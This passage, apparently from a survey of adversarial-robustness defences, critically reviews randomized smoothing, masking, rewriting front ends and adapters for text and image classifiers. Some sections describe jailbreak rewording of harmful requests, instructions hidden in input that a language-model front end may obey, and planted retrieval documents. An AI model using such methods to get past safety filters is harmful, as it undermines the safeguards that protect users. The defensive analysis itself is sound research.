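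Zeng and colleagues report that more than half of the AG News items tolerate five replacements and more than half of the SST-2 sentences tolerate two. Both numbers are probably one too high, because their published algorithm returns the first number of replacements that fails the test. They also report that SST-2 sentences tolerate one replacement at mask rates of 20% to 40%, where the formula allows none. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) reran RanMASK on AG News at a mask rate of 80% and got a median of two replacements, compared with three in the original paper.

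*RobustMask* (2025) applies masking to search engines, where an attacker edits a document to change its rank. It also fine-tunes the model on masked text.

### Results on news and film reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested SelfDenoise with Alpaca, an early open model trained to follow instructions. The main baseline, RanMASK without its usual training, gives Alpaca the text with the markers still in it. They certified 100 test texts from each dataset, using 500 masked copies per text. Each text takes 500 model calls with deletion or 1,000 with filling, plus the calls needed to choose a candidate label. They name running time as the method's main limitation.

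At a budget of 5%, SelfDenoise improved certified accuracy by 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News. These must be relative gains, because accuracy measured on 100 texts can only differ by whole percentage points. The best settings at that budget deleted the markers, so the improvement came from removing symbols that Alpaca handles badly. RoBERTa, the model used in RanMASK, had learned to handle such markers during its original training.

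The empirical tests used two standard attacks, which could query the smoothed system and change up to 10% of the words. DeepWordBug misspells words, and TextBugger misspells or replaces them. The table gives accuracy on 200 texts per dataset.

| System | SST-2, clean | SST-2, DeepWordBug | SST-2, TextBugger | AG News, clean | AG News, DeepWordBug | AG News, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
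| Alpaca alone | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| SAFER | 85.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% | 83.0% | 55.5% | 53.0% |
| RanMASK, untrained | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| SelfDenoise | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

SelfDenoise gained 11.5 and 13 points over the next best system on AG News and lost one point of clean accuracy. On SST-2, its lead over SAFER under the TextBugger attack was three sentences. These tests used a mask rate of only 5%, which hides about one word of a review and two of a news item. The version that did well in them therefore has no certificate against even one word replacement. The certificates apply to a different system, which removes most of the text.

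Some of the measured robustness may also come from disrupting the attack's search. Both attacks try changes, check the model's scores and keep the changes that help. Zeng and colleagues found that the voting rule alone could make this search fail. On AG News, their masked classifier kept 42.7% accuracy under the TextFooler attack when it averaged raw scores and 55.1% when it counted votes. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a randomly masked model became easier to attack as it averaged over more copies, and concluded that its robustness came largely from obstructing the attack. Boytsov and colleagues' randomized ensembles defeated the Square attack in a similar way.

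### Rewriting the whole text

A front end can also rewrite the input without masking. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a rewriter called ATINTER and placed it in front of a frozen BERT classifier. They started from T5, a pretrained model that turns one text into another.

ATINTER's training examples came from TextFooler, which replaces words one at a time until the classifier makes a mistake. T5 learned to turn both the final text and every intermediate version back into the original. The training data also included clean texts paired with themselves, so that the rewriter would leave ordinary input unchanged. Like the guided denoiser of 2017, ATINTER was trained on attacks against the undefended classifier.

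The next table shows how it did against TextFooler. The last two columns give the share of attacks that failed.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, BERT alone | Clean accuracy, with rewriter | Failed attacks, BERT alone | Failed attacks, with rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 92.4% | 92.0% | 4.8% | 24.0% |
| AG News, news topics | 94.9% | 94.7% | 18.2% | 73.0% |
| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 83.5% | 83.0% | 1.1% | 16.1% |

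The rewriter does very little harm to the classification of ordinary inputs. It protects well on AG News, where each item contains many clues to its topic, so the rewriter can miss some replacements without much harm. On the other two datasets, more than three quarters of the attacks still succeed. The rewriter also helps against attacks not used in its training, although on SST-2 it barely raises the share of failed attacks, from 33.9% to 34.2%, for BAE, which uses BERT to choose new words.

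ATINTER transfers better to other classifiers than to other tasks. The rewriter trained for BERT on SST-2 raised the share of failed attacks on RoBERTa from 5.0% to 25.1%. On AG News, the share reached 30.8% with the same rewriter, compared with 73.0% for one trained on that dataset. Increasing the rewriter's size from 60 million to three billion parameters raised the share of failed attacks on SST-2, averaged over five attacks, from 21.9% to 45.9%. A prediction with the standard rewriter takes 95 milliseconds, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains part of the classifier.

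The attacks had no query limit, but none was designed to exploit the rewriter. Gupta and colleagues expect such an attack to be difficult because outsiders never see the rewriter's scores, but they advise users to check this before relying on it. Experience with image front ends gives their argument little support, since attackers defeated MagNet's autoencoders by training similar ones of their own.

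Paraphrasing and back-translation need no such training. A paraphraser is an existing language model prompted to restate the input in other words. Back-translation gets a similar result by translating the text into another language and back. Both can remove odd spellings and strings of symbols that only work in their exact form. But unlike ATINTER, which learned to leave clean text unchanged, they also rewrite ordinary inputs, and a small change of wording may matter in program code, a quotation or a legal question.

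Paraphrasing offers little protection against an attacker who expects it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested paraphrasing in systems that look up documents before answering, where an attacker plants a document for the system to find. Rephrasing the user's question typically weakened the attack by less than 10%, and an attacker who expected the rephrasing did at least as well as before.

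### Harmful requests

In a jailbreak, an attacker rewords a harmful request, which can sometimes get a model trained to refuse such requests to comply. Ji and colleagues tested SelfDenoise on 50 harmful requests to Vicuna-1.5-13B, an open chat model. The system makes ten masked copies of each request, and Vicuna fills the gaps in each copy and then answers it. ChatGPT classifies each answer as harmful or not, and the system returns an answer from the majority group. Each request takes 20 calls to Vicuna and ten to ChatGPT.

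Ji and colleagues compared it with untrained RanMASK and with SmoothLLM, which changes random characters instead of masking words. They counted a defence as successful only if the model recognised the request as harmful and refused it. Replies saying that the model did not understand the request counted as failures. The table lists both outcomes at a noise level of 30%, as percentages of the 50 requests.

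| Test | SmoothLLM, refused | SmoothLLM, not understood | RanMASK, refused | RanMASK, not understood | SelfDenoise, refused | SelfDenoise, not understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ready-made attack | 24 | 76 | 86 | 14 | 100 | 0 |
| Second ready-made attack | 54 | 24 | 78 | 8 | 86 | 0 |
| Attack on the defended system | 50 | 18 | 66 | 8 | 68 | 0 |

SelfDenoise has the most refusals in every row, but a reply showing that the model did not understand the request gives the attacker nothing either. If both outcomes count as safe, RanMASK equals SelfDenoise against the ready-made attacks and beats it by 74% to 68% when the attack targets the defended system. On this evidence, filling the gaps makes replies more sensible without preventing more harm. Sensible replies still matter to ordinary users, because a model that cannot understand a damaged harmful request will probably struggle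 with a damaged harmless one too.

The last row is an upper bound on robustness because the attacker had only 20 attempts per request and Ji and colleagues did not run the first attack against the defended system. That attack requires probabilities that the smoothed model does not provide.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested defences against an adaptive attacker with full access. Most of the deterministic defences fell to nearly 0% robustness. The randomized defences appeared much more robust, but Chen and colleagues do not trust that result, because randomness can stop an attack from finding weaknesses that exist.

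They therefore certified a simpler task, which is detecting whether a request is harmful. The detector is a language model with a suitable prompt, and it judges many noisy copies of the request. Suppose each token, a word or part of a word, is masked independently with probability m. If the detector flags a share p of the original request's copies, then after d replacements it still flags at least

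p − (1 − m^d)

of them. Chen and colleagues do not require a majority. Their system blocks a request if it flags more than 46 copies in a million, which makes certificates possible at low mask rates. With m at 10%, both of two replaced tokens are hidden in 1% of the copies. A detector that flags 99.5% of the original's copies must still flag at least 0.5% after the attack, far above the threshold.

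With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius on 50 requests was 2.00 tokens with masking and 2.02 with random token replacement. Each certificate used a million noisy copies of the request. The detection threshold was so low that even a deployed detector would need tens of thousands of copies per request to apply it. A threshold this low also risks blocking harmless requests. Chen and colleagues chose it using ordinary prompts but did not measure the false alarm rate separately. When they raised it to 10% in a comparison of six systems, the average radius fell to zero.

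### Inserted words and fresh wording

A certificate for replaced words assumes that the attacker leaves the length unchanged. Huang and colleagues point out that inserting a single word already voids it. Their own method, CERT-ED, deletes each word independently with probability q and closes up the text. It covers any mixture of replacements, insertions and deletions up to

r = ⌊ log_q( (2 + p₂ − p₁) / 2 ) ⌋

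where p₁ is a lower bound on the leading label's share of the vote and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. With q at 0.9 and a nearly unanimous vote, r is 6. At least half the emails in a spam dataset reached this limit, and clean accuracy was 97.8%, compared with 98.0% for an unsmoothed classifier. CERT-ED fine-tunes its classifier, but the proof does not depend on this. SelfDenoise could use the same guarantee at high mask rates if it deleted each word independently instead of removing a fixed share.

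Six edits are few for an attacker who can rewrite the whole message. The attacker can reword a harmful request entirely while keeping its meaning. The new version may differ from the original by as many words as an unrelated sentence would, so the certificate does not cover it. Conversely, changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens carried the harmful meaning of each request, and the average was about three. A detector that judges meaning correctly should therefore change its answer after about three well-chosen changes, so any useful radius for short requests must be small.

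Attacks that reword text are also effective against masked classifiers in practice. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), RanMASK kept only 19.8% accuracy on AG News under MAYA, an attack that can reword phrases and whole sentences.

A more recent test had a different result, but its attacker was weaker. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that compares each request with a store of known attacks and then has a language model inspect it. When 1,440 known attacks were reworded until they no longer resembled the stored ones, 16.1% got past the comparison. Only 1.4% produced a harmful answer, compared with 4.9% without rewording. The rewording targeted only the comparison and probably spoiled some of the attacks. An attacker who adapted to the whole filter might do much better.

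### A front end that can take instructions

A language model used as a front end receives the defender's instruction and the attacker's text together, so it may act on the attacker's text instead of repairing it. An image denoiser avoids this risk because it treats its input only as a picture. The risk applies to SelfDenoise when it fills in masked words, and to any paraphraser that works from a prompt. At a mask rate of 5%, most of an instruction hidden in the input survives in every masked copy, so voting across the copies may not remove its effect. The smoothing certificate covers the repair step because it treats repair and classification as one function, but it holds for only a few replaced words, and an instruction can be longer.

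A paraphraser can misread its task even without an attack of this kind. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used GPT-4o to paraphrase inputs before another language model classified them. With the prompt recommended in earlier work, GPT-4o kept returning a sentence about the date of its training data instead of a paraphrase. It worked only after the researchers wrote a new prompt that put the task in the system instructions and the input text in the user's message.

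Separating the two in this way makes confusion less likely, but the model still receives both as text. A rewriter trained for one task, such as ATINTER, has no prompt for an attacker to override, though an attacker may still find inputs that it rewrites badly. Even a perfect paraphraser preserves the meaning of its input, so a harmful instruction written in plain language is still harmful after paraphrasing.

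## Denoiser in front or adapter inside: direct comparisons

A defender who has the classifier's weights can use randomized smoothing without a denoiser by training adapters inside the classifier to help it label noisy images, while its original weights stay fixed. Fu and Wang (2024) report in *Certified PEFTSmoothing* that adapters beat every denoiser on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points. The real lead is probably much smaller, and on ImageNet the denoiser is clearly ahead. A defender can also keep the denoiser and adapt the classifier to its output.

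### Three kinds of adapter

Fu and Wang try three ways of changing the behaviour of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters. The model cuts a picture into 196 patches, represents each patch by a vector of 768 numbers, and passes the vectors through 12 blocks, which can update each patch's vector using information from the others.

- LoRA adds a correction to some of the weight matrices. A layer that computed h = W₀x now computes h = W₀x + BAx, where W₀ stays fixed and training changes only the thin matrices B and A.
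- An adapter layer is a small network inside each block. It compresses each vector, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result and adds it to the original vector.
- Soft prompts are extra vectors that the patches can draw on as if they were further patches. There are 100 of them in each block.

Training adds fresh Gaussian noise η to every picture x and adjusts only the new parameters θ:

min_θ E [ CE( F_θ(x + η), y ) ]

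This is Cohen and colleagues' noise training with far fewer parameters free to move, and the certificate remains valid.

LoRA needs very few parameters. Fu and Wang correct two matrices per block, each with 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. At rank 2, B and A together have 3,072 entries. Adding the ten-class output layer gives

12 × 2 × 3,072 + 7,690 = 81,418

which matches the 0.081 million trained parameters they report. Soft prompts need 0.929 million and adapter layers 3.387 million.

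### The radius behind "over 98%"

Fu and Wang's main result is a certified accuracy of 98.2% for LoRA on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.7% for a downloaded diffusion model in front of a frozen classifier. They give no radius for the 98.2%. Their table arranges results by noise level σ, but the figures for earlier methods are certified accuracies at a radius. Carlini and colleagues measured the 76.7%, listed under σ = 0.25, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25.

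The LoRA figures most likely apply to radius 0, where a picture counts if the system labels it correctly with a certificate of any size. The next table compares the methods at radius 0, using the same classifier design for each. The last entry in the bottom row comes from a later paper that used a sample of 1,000 pictures.

| Noise level σ | LoRA, no denoiser | Diffusion denoiser, frozen classifier | Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier |
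|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 91.2% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 77.0% | 81.5% |
| 1.0 | 94.6% | 49.5% | 54.4% |

At σ = 0.25, the lead over the frozen classifier shrinks from 21.5 points to 10.1. At heavier noise, the lead is still suspiciously large. Quadrupling the noise lowers LoRA's score by less than four points and the diffusion systems' scores by more than 36. The 98.2% is also higher than the 97.9% that Carlini and colleagues' copy of this classifier scores on clean images.

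Enlarging the pictures may explain why accuracy hardly falls as the noise grows. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels square, and ViT-B/16 needs them enlarged to 224. If Fu and Wang added the noise after enlarging, each original pixel received 49 independent noise values, and averaging these reduces the noise sevenfold. Noise with σ = 1.0 would then be equivalent to about 0.14 at the original size, which is lighter than the lightest noise in the other experiments. The certificates would shrink as well, because a change of 0.07 to the small picture becomes a change of about 0.5 to the enlarged one. Repeating the test with noise added at 32 pixels would show whether this conjecture is correct.

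### ImageNet, and the classifier behind the denoiser

On ImageNet, where the pictures do not need this enlargement, LoRA's lead disappears.

| Method | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 61.1% | 39.0% |
| Soft prompts | 38.7% | 16.0% |
| Adapter layers | 24.1% | 11.4% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 62.4% | 34.7% |

Fu and Wang compare these figures with the diffusion system's certified accuracies of 71.1% and 54.3% at radii of 0.5 and 1.0. They call LoRA comparable and the denoiser slightly ahead, but the denoiser leads by 10 and 15 points. If LoRA's figures apply to radius 0, the matching diffusion figures are 77.1% and 60.0%, and the lead grows to 16 and 21 points.

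Their table also gives the LoRA model at σ = 0.5 a clean accuracy of 3.9%. This can't be the smoothed system's clean accuracy, which can't be lower than its certified accuracy. It may be the adapted network's accuracy on single images without noise, which it never saw during fine-tuning. If so, an operator would have to switch the adapter off for ordinary requests, which is easy because the original weights are intact.

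Some of the classifiers differed too. The CIFAR-10 comparison with the diffusion denoiser is fair in this respect, since Carlini and colleagues also used a ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining. The DnCNN figures come from Salman and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-110. On ImageNet the difference favours the denoiser, which was paired with a 305-million-parameter BEiT classifier. When Lei and colleagues paired the same diffusion model with a weaker transformer, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 61.0%. That nearly matches LoRA's 61.1% if LoRA's figure is also for radius 0.5, and beats LoRA if the figure is for radius 0.

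In one experiment, Fu and Wang used the same vision transformer to compare soft prompts with a DnCNN denoiser placed in front of the classifier. Soft prompts gave higher accuracy on noisy images at every noise level. This is good evidence against small custom denoisers, but it does not apply to diffusion models.

### Trained parameters and the cost of a prediction

Fu and Wang state that adapters need 1,000 times fewer trained parameters than diffusion denoisers and ten times fewer than DnCNN. The table uses their counts for CIFAR-10, in millions. The last column adds the denoiser's parameters to the classifier's 86.6 million.

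| Defence | Trained by the defender | Used for every noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.081 | 86.6 |
| DnCNN denoiser | 0.558 | 87.2 |
| Soft prompts | 0.929 | 87.5 |
| Adapter layers | 3.387 | 90.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Downloaded diffusion model | 0 | 139.1 |

For LoRA the true ratios are about 650 and 7. Soft prompts and adapter layers have more trained parameters than DnCNN. Fu and Wang also count the diffusion model's 52.5 million parameters as trained, although a defender who downloads the model trains none of them. To count the publisher's training consistently, they would also have to count the vision transformer's pretraining. Counting the diffusion model's parameters makes more sense for kinds of pictures that no public diffusion model covers.

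The stronger argument for adapters is the amount of computation per prediction. LoRA adds none, because W₀x + BAx equals (W₀ + BA)x, so the operator can add BA to the weight matrix once. A denoiser has to process every noisy copy, and this can take far more computation than its parameter count suggests. DnCNN applies its 0.558 million weights at every pixel, so a 224 × 224 image takes about 28 billion multiplications, compared with roughly 17 billion for the whole ViT-B/16.

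In *PromptSmooth*, Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues timed three defences on a medical model. Certifying one image took 4 minutes 40 seconds with a diffusion denoiser, 17 seconds with a custom denoiser and 1.9 seconds with learned text prompts. Preparing the custom denoiser took nearly nine hours, while preparing the prompts took 40 seconds.

The diffusion model does have the practical advantage of handling every noise level, whereas Fu and Wang fine-tune separately for each σ. With LoRA, the separate versions take little storage, and they might suit the dual smoothing of Sun and colleagues, who note that their network for choosing σ can also route each image to a classifier specialised for that noise level.

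### What freezing the classifier costs

Carlini and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by leaving the classifier behind a diffusion denoiser unchanged. They fine-tuned all the weights of two classifiers on CIFAR-10 images that they had first made noisy and then denoised. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. The clean accuracies and the results up to radius 0.75 are from the systems with σ = 0.25.

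| Classifier | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, frozen | 83.8 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 85.9 | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Vision transformer, frozen | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Freezing the classifier instead of fine-tuning it lowers accuracy at radius 0.5 by 8.1 points for the Wide-ResNet and 2.5 points for the transformer. The transformer loses less because it is more robust to the changes denoising makes to an image. Fine-tuning also improves clean accuracy, so its only drawbacks are the extra computation and the need to change the classifier's weights. At radius 0.5, the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet is slightly more accurate than the frozen transformer, with less than half the parameters and no extra training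 data.

The loss arises because denoised pictures differ from the clean ones that the classifier learned from. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* derives the difference from the diffusion formula. If ε is the noise in the picture and ε̂ the diffusion model's estimate of it, the denoised picture is

x̂ = x + √((1 − α)/α) · (ε − ε̂) = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

Any error in the noise estimate therefore stays in the picture, multiplied by σ. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the difference between clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ, both in colour values and in a measure of visual similarity. Statisticians call this change in a model's inputs covariate shift.

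### Seeking out hard pictures or leaving them out

Anyone fine-tuning a classifier on denoised pictures has to decide what to do with the worst ones. A denoiser may blur a dog until it is hard to recognise, or turn it into a cat. The classifier should learn from the blurred dog, but keeping the label "dog" on the cat could teach it something false.

The covariate-shift study looks for the hard cases. For each training picture it draws random noise, then changes the noise in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising. The classifier learns from the result:

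min_φ E [ max_ε L( f_φ(x̂(ε)), y ) ]

Here φ stands for the classifier's weights, and the frozen denoiser produces x̂(ε) from the picture with noise ε. In the main experiments, the search takes a single gradient step. The method is a form of adversarial training in which the attack alters the defender's noise instead of the picture.

The next table gives certified accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a BEiT-v2 transformer with 87 million parameters on ImageNet. The first row shows a ResNet-110 trained on noisy images without a denoiser.

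| Classifier | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained, no denoiser | 61.0 | 43.0 | 22.0 | not compared | not compared | not compared |
| Frozen behind denoiser | 61.4 | 45.2 | 23.0 | 62 | 54 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 69.6 | 57.0 | 42.8 | 68 | 59 | 39 |
| Fine-tuned on adversarial noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 | 40 |

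On CIFAR-10, a frozen ResNet-110 behind a diffusion model does about as well as one trained on noisy images from the start. Fine-tuning the classifier behind the denoiser does much better than either, so most of the benefit comes from combining denoising with classifier training. The additional gain from adversarial noise is less certain, because the tests used 500 CIFAR-10 images and only 100 from ImageNet. On ImageNet, fine-tuning with adversarial noise leads ordinary fine-tuning by six images at radius 0.5 and by one at radius 2.0.

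Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, take the opposite approach. Their method, FT-CADIS, makes several denoised copies of each training picture and trains only on those the classifier labels correctly. It treats the others as hallucinated, meaning that the denoiser has destroyed what the picture showed. If every copy is mislabelled, it keeps the one closest to the right label.

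This rule doesn't distinguish between an image of a dog that has been changed into a cat and a blurred image of a dog that the classifier doesn't yet recognise. Jang and colleagues reduce the problem by repeating the selection at every training step, so that excluded copies return once the classifier has learned to recognise them.

A second loss term adds adversarial training, but only for pictures where the classifier labels every denoised copy correctly. Without this restriction, certified accuracy at radius 0 fell from 48.1% to 11.2% in a test on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0. In the same test, FT-CADIS was less accurate at radius 0 than ordinary fine-tuning on all denoised copies (48.1% compared with 54.4%), but more accurate at large radii (23.7% compared with 17.3% at radius 1.5).

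In the main CIFAR-10 results, FT-CADIS certified 68.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 39.9% at 1.0, compared with 65.5% and 35.5% for Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned transformer. FT-CADIS updated all the classifier's weights in those tests. On ImageNet, it froze a ViT-B/16 except for its output layer and added rank-4 LoRA matrices.

| System on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
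|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, frozen BEiT | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Diffusion denoiser, ViT-B/16 with LoRA | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% |

The adapted classifier is less than a third as large as the frozen one, yet it matches it at radius 0.5 and is ten points ahead at radius 2.0. These results also give the best available indication of what a denoiser adds to an adapter. At radius 0, LoRA behind the diffusion model scores 77.0% at σ = 0.5 and 66.2% at σ = 1.0. Fu and Wang's LoRA without a denoiser scores 61.1% and 39.0%, again assuming those figures are for radius 0. The two classifiers have the same design but different pretraining, so the denoiser may not account for all of the gap.

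LoRA reduced the number of trained parameters by 99%, to 0.9 million, most of them in the output layer. It reduced training computation by only a quarter, from 11.2 GPU-days to 8.4, because the diffusion model still had to clean every training image and the gradients still had to pass through the whole classifier. Certification took more computation than training. Each ImageNet image took about four minutes on eight GPUs, so certifying the 1,000 test images took about 22 GPU-days.

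Neither paper tested its method against the other's, and their results are hard to combine. Both put a frozen ResNet-110 behind the same CIFAR-10 diffusion model with σ = 0.5. At radius 0.5, Jang and colleagues list 50.2% for this baseline and the covariate-shift study lists 39.8%. That difference is larger than either method's lead over its closest rival in the same test, so it is still unclear which method treats hard images better.

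### Learned text prompts in medical models

Hussein and colleagues used the same classifier for every defence. They worked with medical vision-language models, which turn an image and a written description of each class into vectors and choose the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. PromptSmooth keeps the image and text encoders frozen and replaces the description's wording with five learned vectors, so in effect it adjusts only the final comparison between classes.

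The few-shot version learns these vectors from 16 noisy labelled pictures per class. Another version also adjusts them for each test picture, by making 100 noisy copies and taking one gradient step to make the model's answers more confident and more consistent. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent on microscope pictures of nine tissue types. The clean accuracies are for the systems that produced the results at radius 0.25.

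| Defence | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 38.2 | 20.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Prompts learned on clean pictures | 71.6 | 56.0 | 16.4 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Custom denoiser | 55.0 | 39.2 | 31.0 | 17.4 | 14.6 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 53.0 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| Prompts learned on noisy pictures | 81.2 | 67.6 | 52.2 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
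| The same, adjusted for each picture | 82.0 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 48.4 | 45.6 |

The last row should not count as certified. The smoothing proof requires a fixed base classifier, but this row's prompts depend on the test picture, so an attacker who changes the picture also changes the classifier. Without that row, learned prompts lead the diffusion denoiser by 19 points at radius 0.25 and are about level with it at radius 1.0 and above.

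Part of the prompts' lead at small radii comes from learning the tissue types from labelled examples, not from handling noise better. The denoisers worked with a model that had seen no such examples. Learning prompts from clean examples alone raised clean accuracy by 15 points. A fairer comparison would be against a denoiser combined with prompts learned on denoised images.

Some of the certificates also carry little information. A model that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable but, as Cullen and colleagues warned, useless. The undefended model probably gives nearly every noisy picture the same label, since its accuracy at radii of 1.0 and above is 11.0%, or about one ninth. The version that adjusts to each picture without labelled examples shows the same pattern on chest X-rays with three classes, where its certified accuracy stays near 33% as the radius grows.

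### Patterns added to the pixels, and other mixed forms

All these adapters require the classifier's weights. For a classifier that only answers queries, Fu and Wang propose a version that adds a learned pattern to the picture. A frozen encoder summarises the picture, and a small trained decoder turns the summary into the pattern h(x). The classifier receives

x̃ = clip( x + a · h(x) ) + η

where a sets the pattern's strength. Training estimates the gradient by shifting all the trained parameters slightly in a random direction and comparing the classifier's answers. Although its inventors class it with adapters, this is a front end, because a trained network changes the input and the classifier stays untouched. It doesn't remove noise, however. It adds something that makes the noisy picture easier to classify.

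On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this version scored 83%, compared with 60% for a DnCNN denoiser. It nearly matched a diffusion denoiser at small radii and did better at radii above 0.4. But the formula adds the noise after the pattern, so the certificate covers only changes to the combined picture. An attacker who changes x also changes h(x). If h can change by up to λ for each unit of change in x, a radius of R for the combined picture guarantees only R/(1 + aλ) for the original. Adding the noise first and computing the pattern from the noisy picture would fix this.

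A denoiser can also be part of the classifier. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, add noise to a picture, pass it through a frozen diffusion network and train a small classification head on the network's internal features, without adversarial training. One head labelled 73% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when they were clean and 56% under AutoAttack.

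The 56% can't be right as a measure of robustness. The same head scored only 44.4% under APGD, a version of PGD included in AutoAttack, and the full suite can't leave more images correctly classified than one of its components does. Random noise in the input may explain the contradiction if the noise differed between attacks. Another head scored 49.2% under 20-step PGD but 5% under AutoAttack, so the PGD scores are not reliable either. Yagoda and colleagues acknowledge that their models remain behind the best adversarially trained ones.

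### No matched test under ℓ∞ attack

None of these papers compares an adversarially trained adapter with an adversarially trained front end under an adaptive ℓ∞ attack. The closest result is an ℓ∞ certificate that Jang and colleagues derive from their ℓ2 certificate. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.43. At that budget, FT-CADIS certifies 71.8% of pictures, compared with 62.9% for a diffusion denoiser with a frozen classifier. These certificates hold against adaptive attacks, but the test doesn't compare an adapter with a front end, because both systems have a denoiser and FT-CADIS changed all the classifier's weights. The usual budget of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and FT-CADIS certifies only 24.2% of pictures at a radius of 1.5.

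Results on noisy images may not carry over to adversarial attacks. Unlike Vaishnavi and colleagues' U-net, LoRA adds almost no capacity for robust classification, so it has to redirect the classifier's existing capacity. A fair test would use the same pretrained classifier and training attack for both defences, then run AutoAttack on each. It would also need attacks computed on the undefended classifier, since a front end can mask gradients.

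### The options side by side

The table covers the adapters and the main kinds of front end. Every method with a certificate needs about 100 noisy copies of the input for a prediction and 10,000 or more for a useful certificate. The ImageNet clean accuracies for denoisers are from the systems that did best at radius 0.5.

| Defence | Access to the classifier | Training cost | Inference cost | Reuse across models | Clean accuracy | Guarantee |
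|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front end trained on attacks | gradients | repeated PGD through both networks | one pass through both networks | partial, with large losses | 63.5% to 80.1%, CIFAR-10 | none |
| Custom denoiser | gradients, or queries and a surrogate | an hour to two days per noise level | denoiser and classifier for every copy | good on ImageNet | 60%, ImageNet | ℓ2 certificate |
| Downloaded diffusion denoiser | queries | none | diffusion model and classifier for every copy | any classifier | 82.8%, ImageNet | ℓ2 certificate |
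| LoRA on noisy pictures | weights | fine-tuning for each noise level | classifier alone for every copy | none | 61.1%, ImageNet, if measured at radius 0 | ℓ2 certificate |
| Text prompts learned on noisy pictures | gradients | 40 seconds | classifier alone for every copy | none | 81.2%, tissue pictures | ℓ2 certificate |
| Learned pattern on the pixels | queries | many queries | encoder, decoder and classifier for every copy | untested | 83%, CIFAR-10, if measured at radius 0 | ℓ2 certificate if the noise comes first |
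| Diffusion denoiser and LoRA | weights | 8.4 GPU-days, ImageNet | diffusion model and classifier for every copy | denoiser only | 81.1%, ImageNet | ℓ2 certificate |
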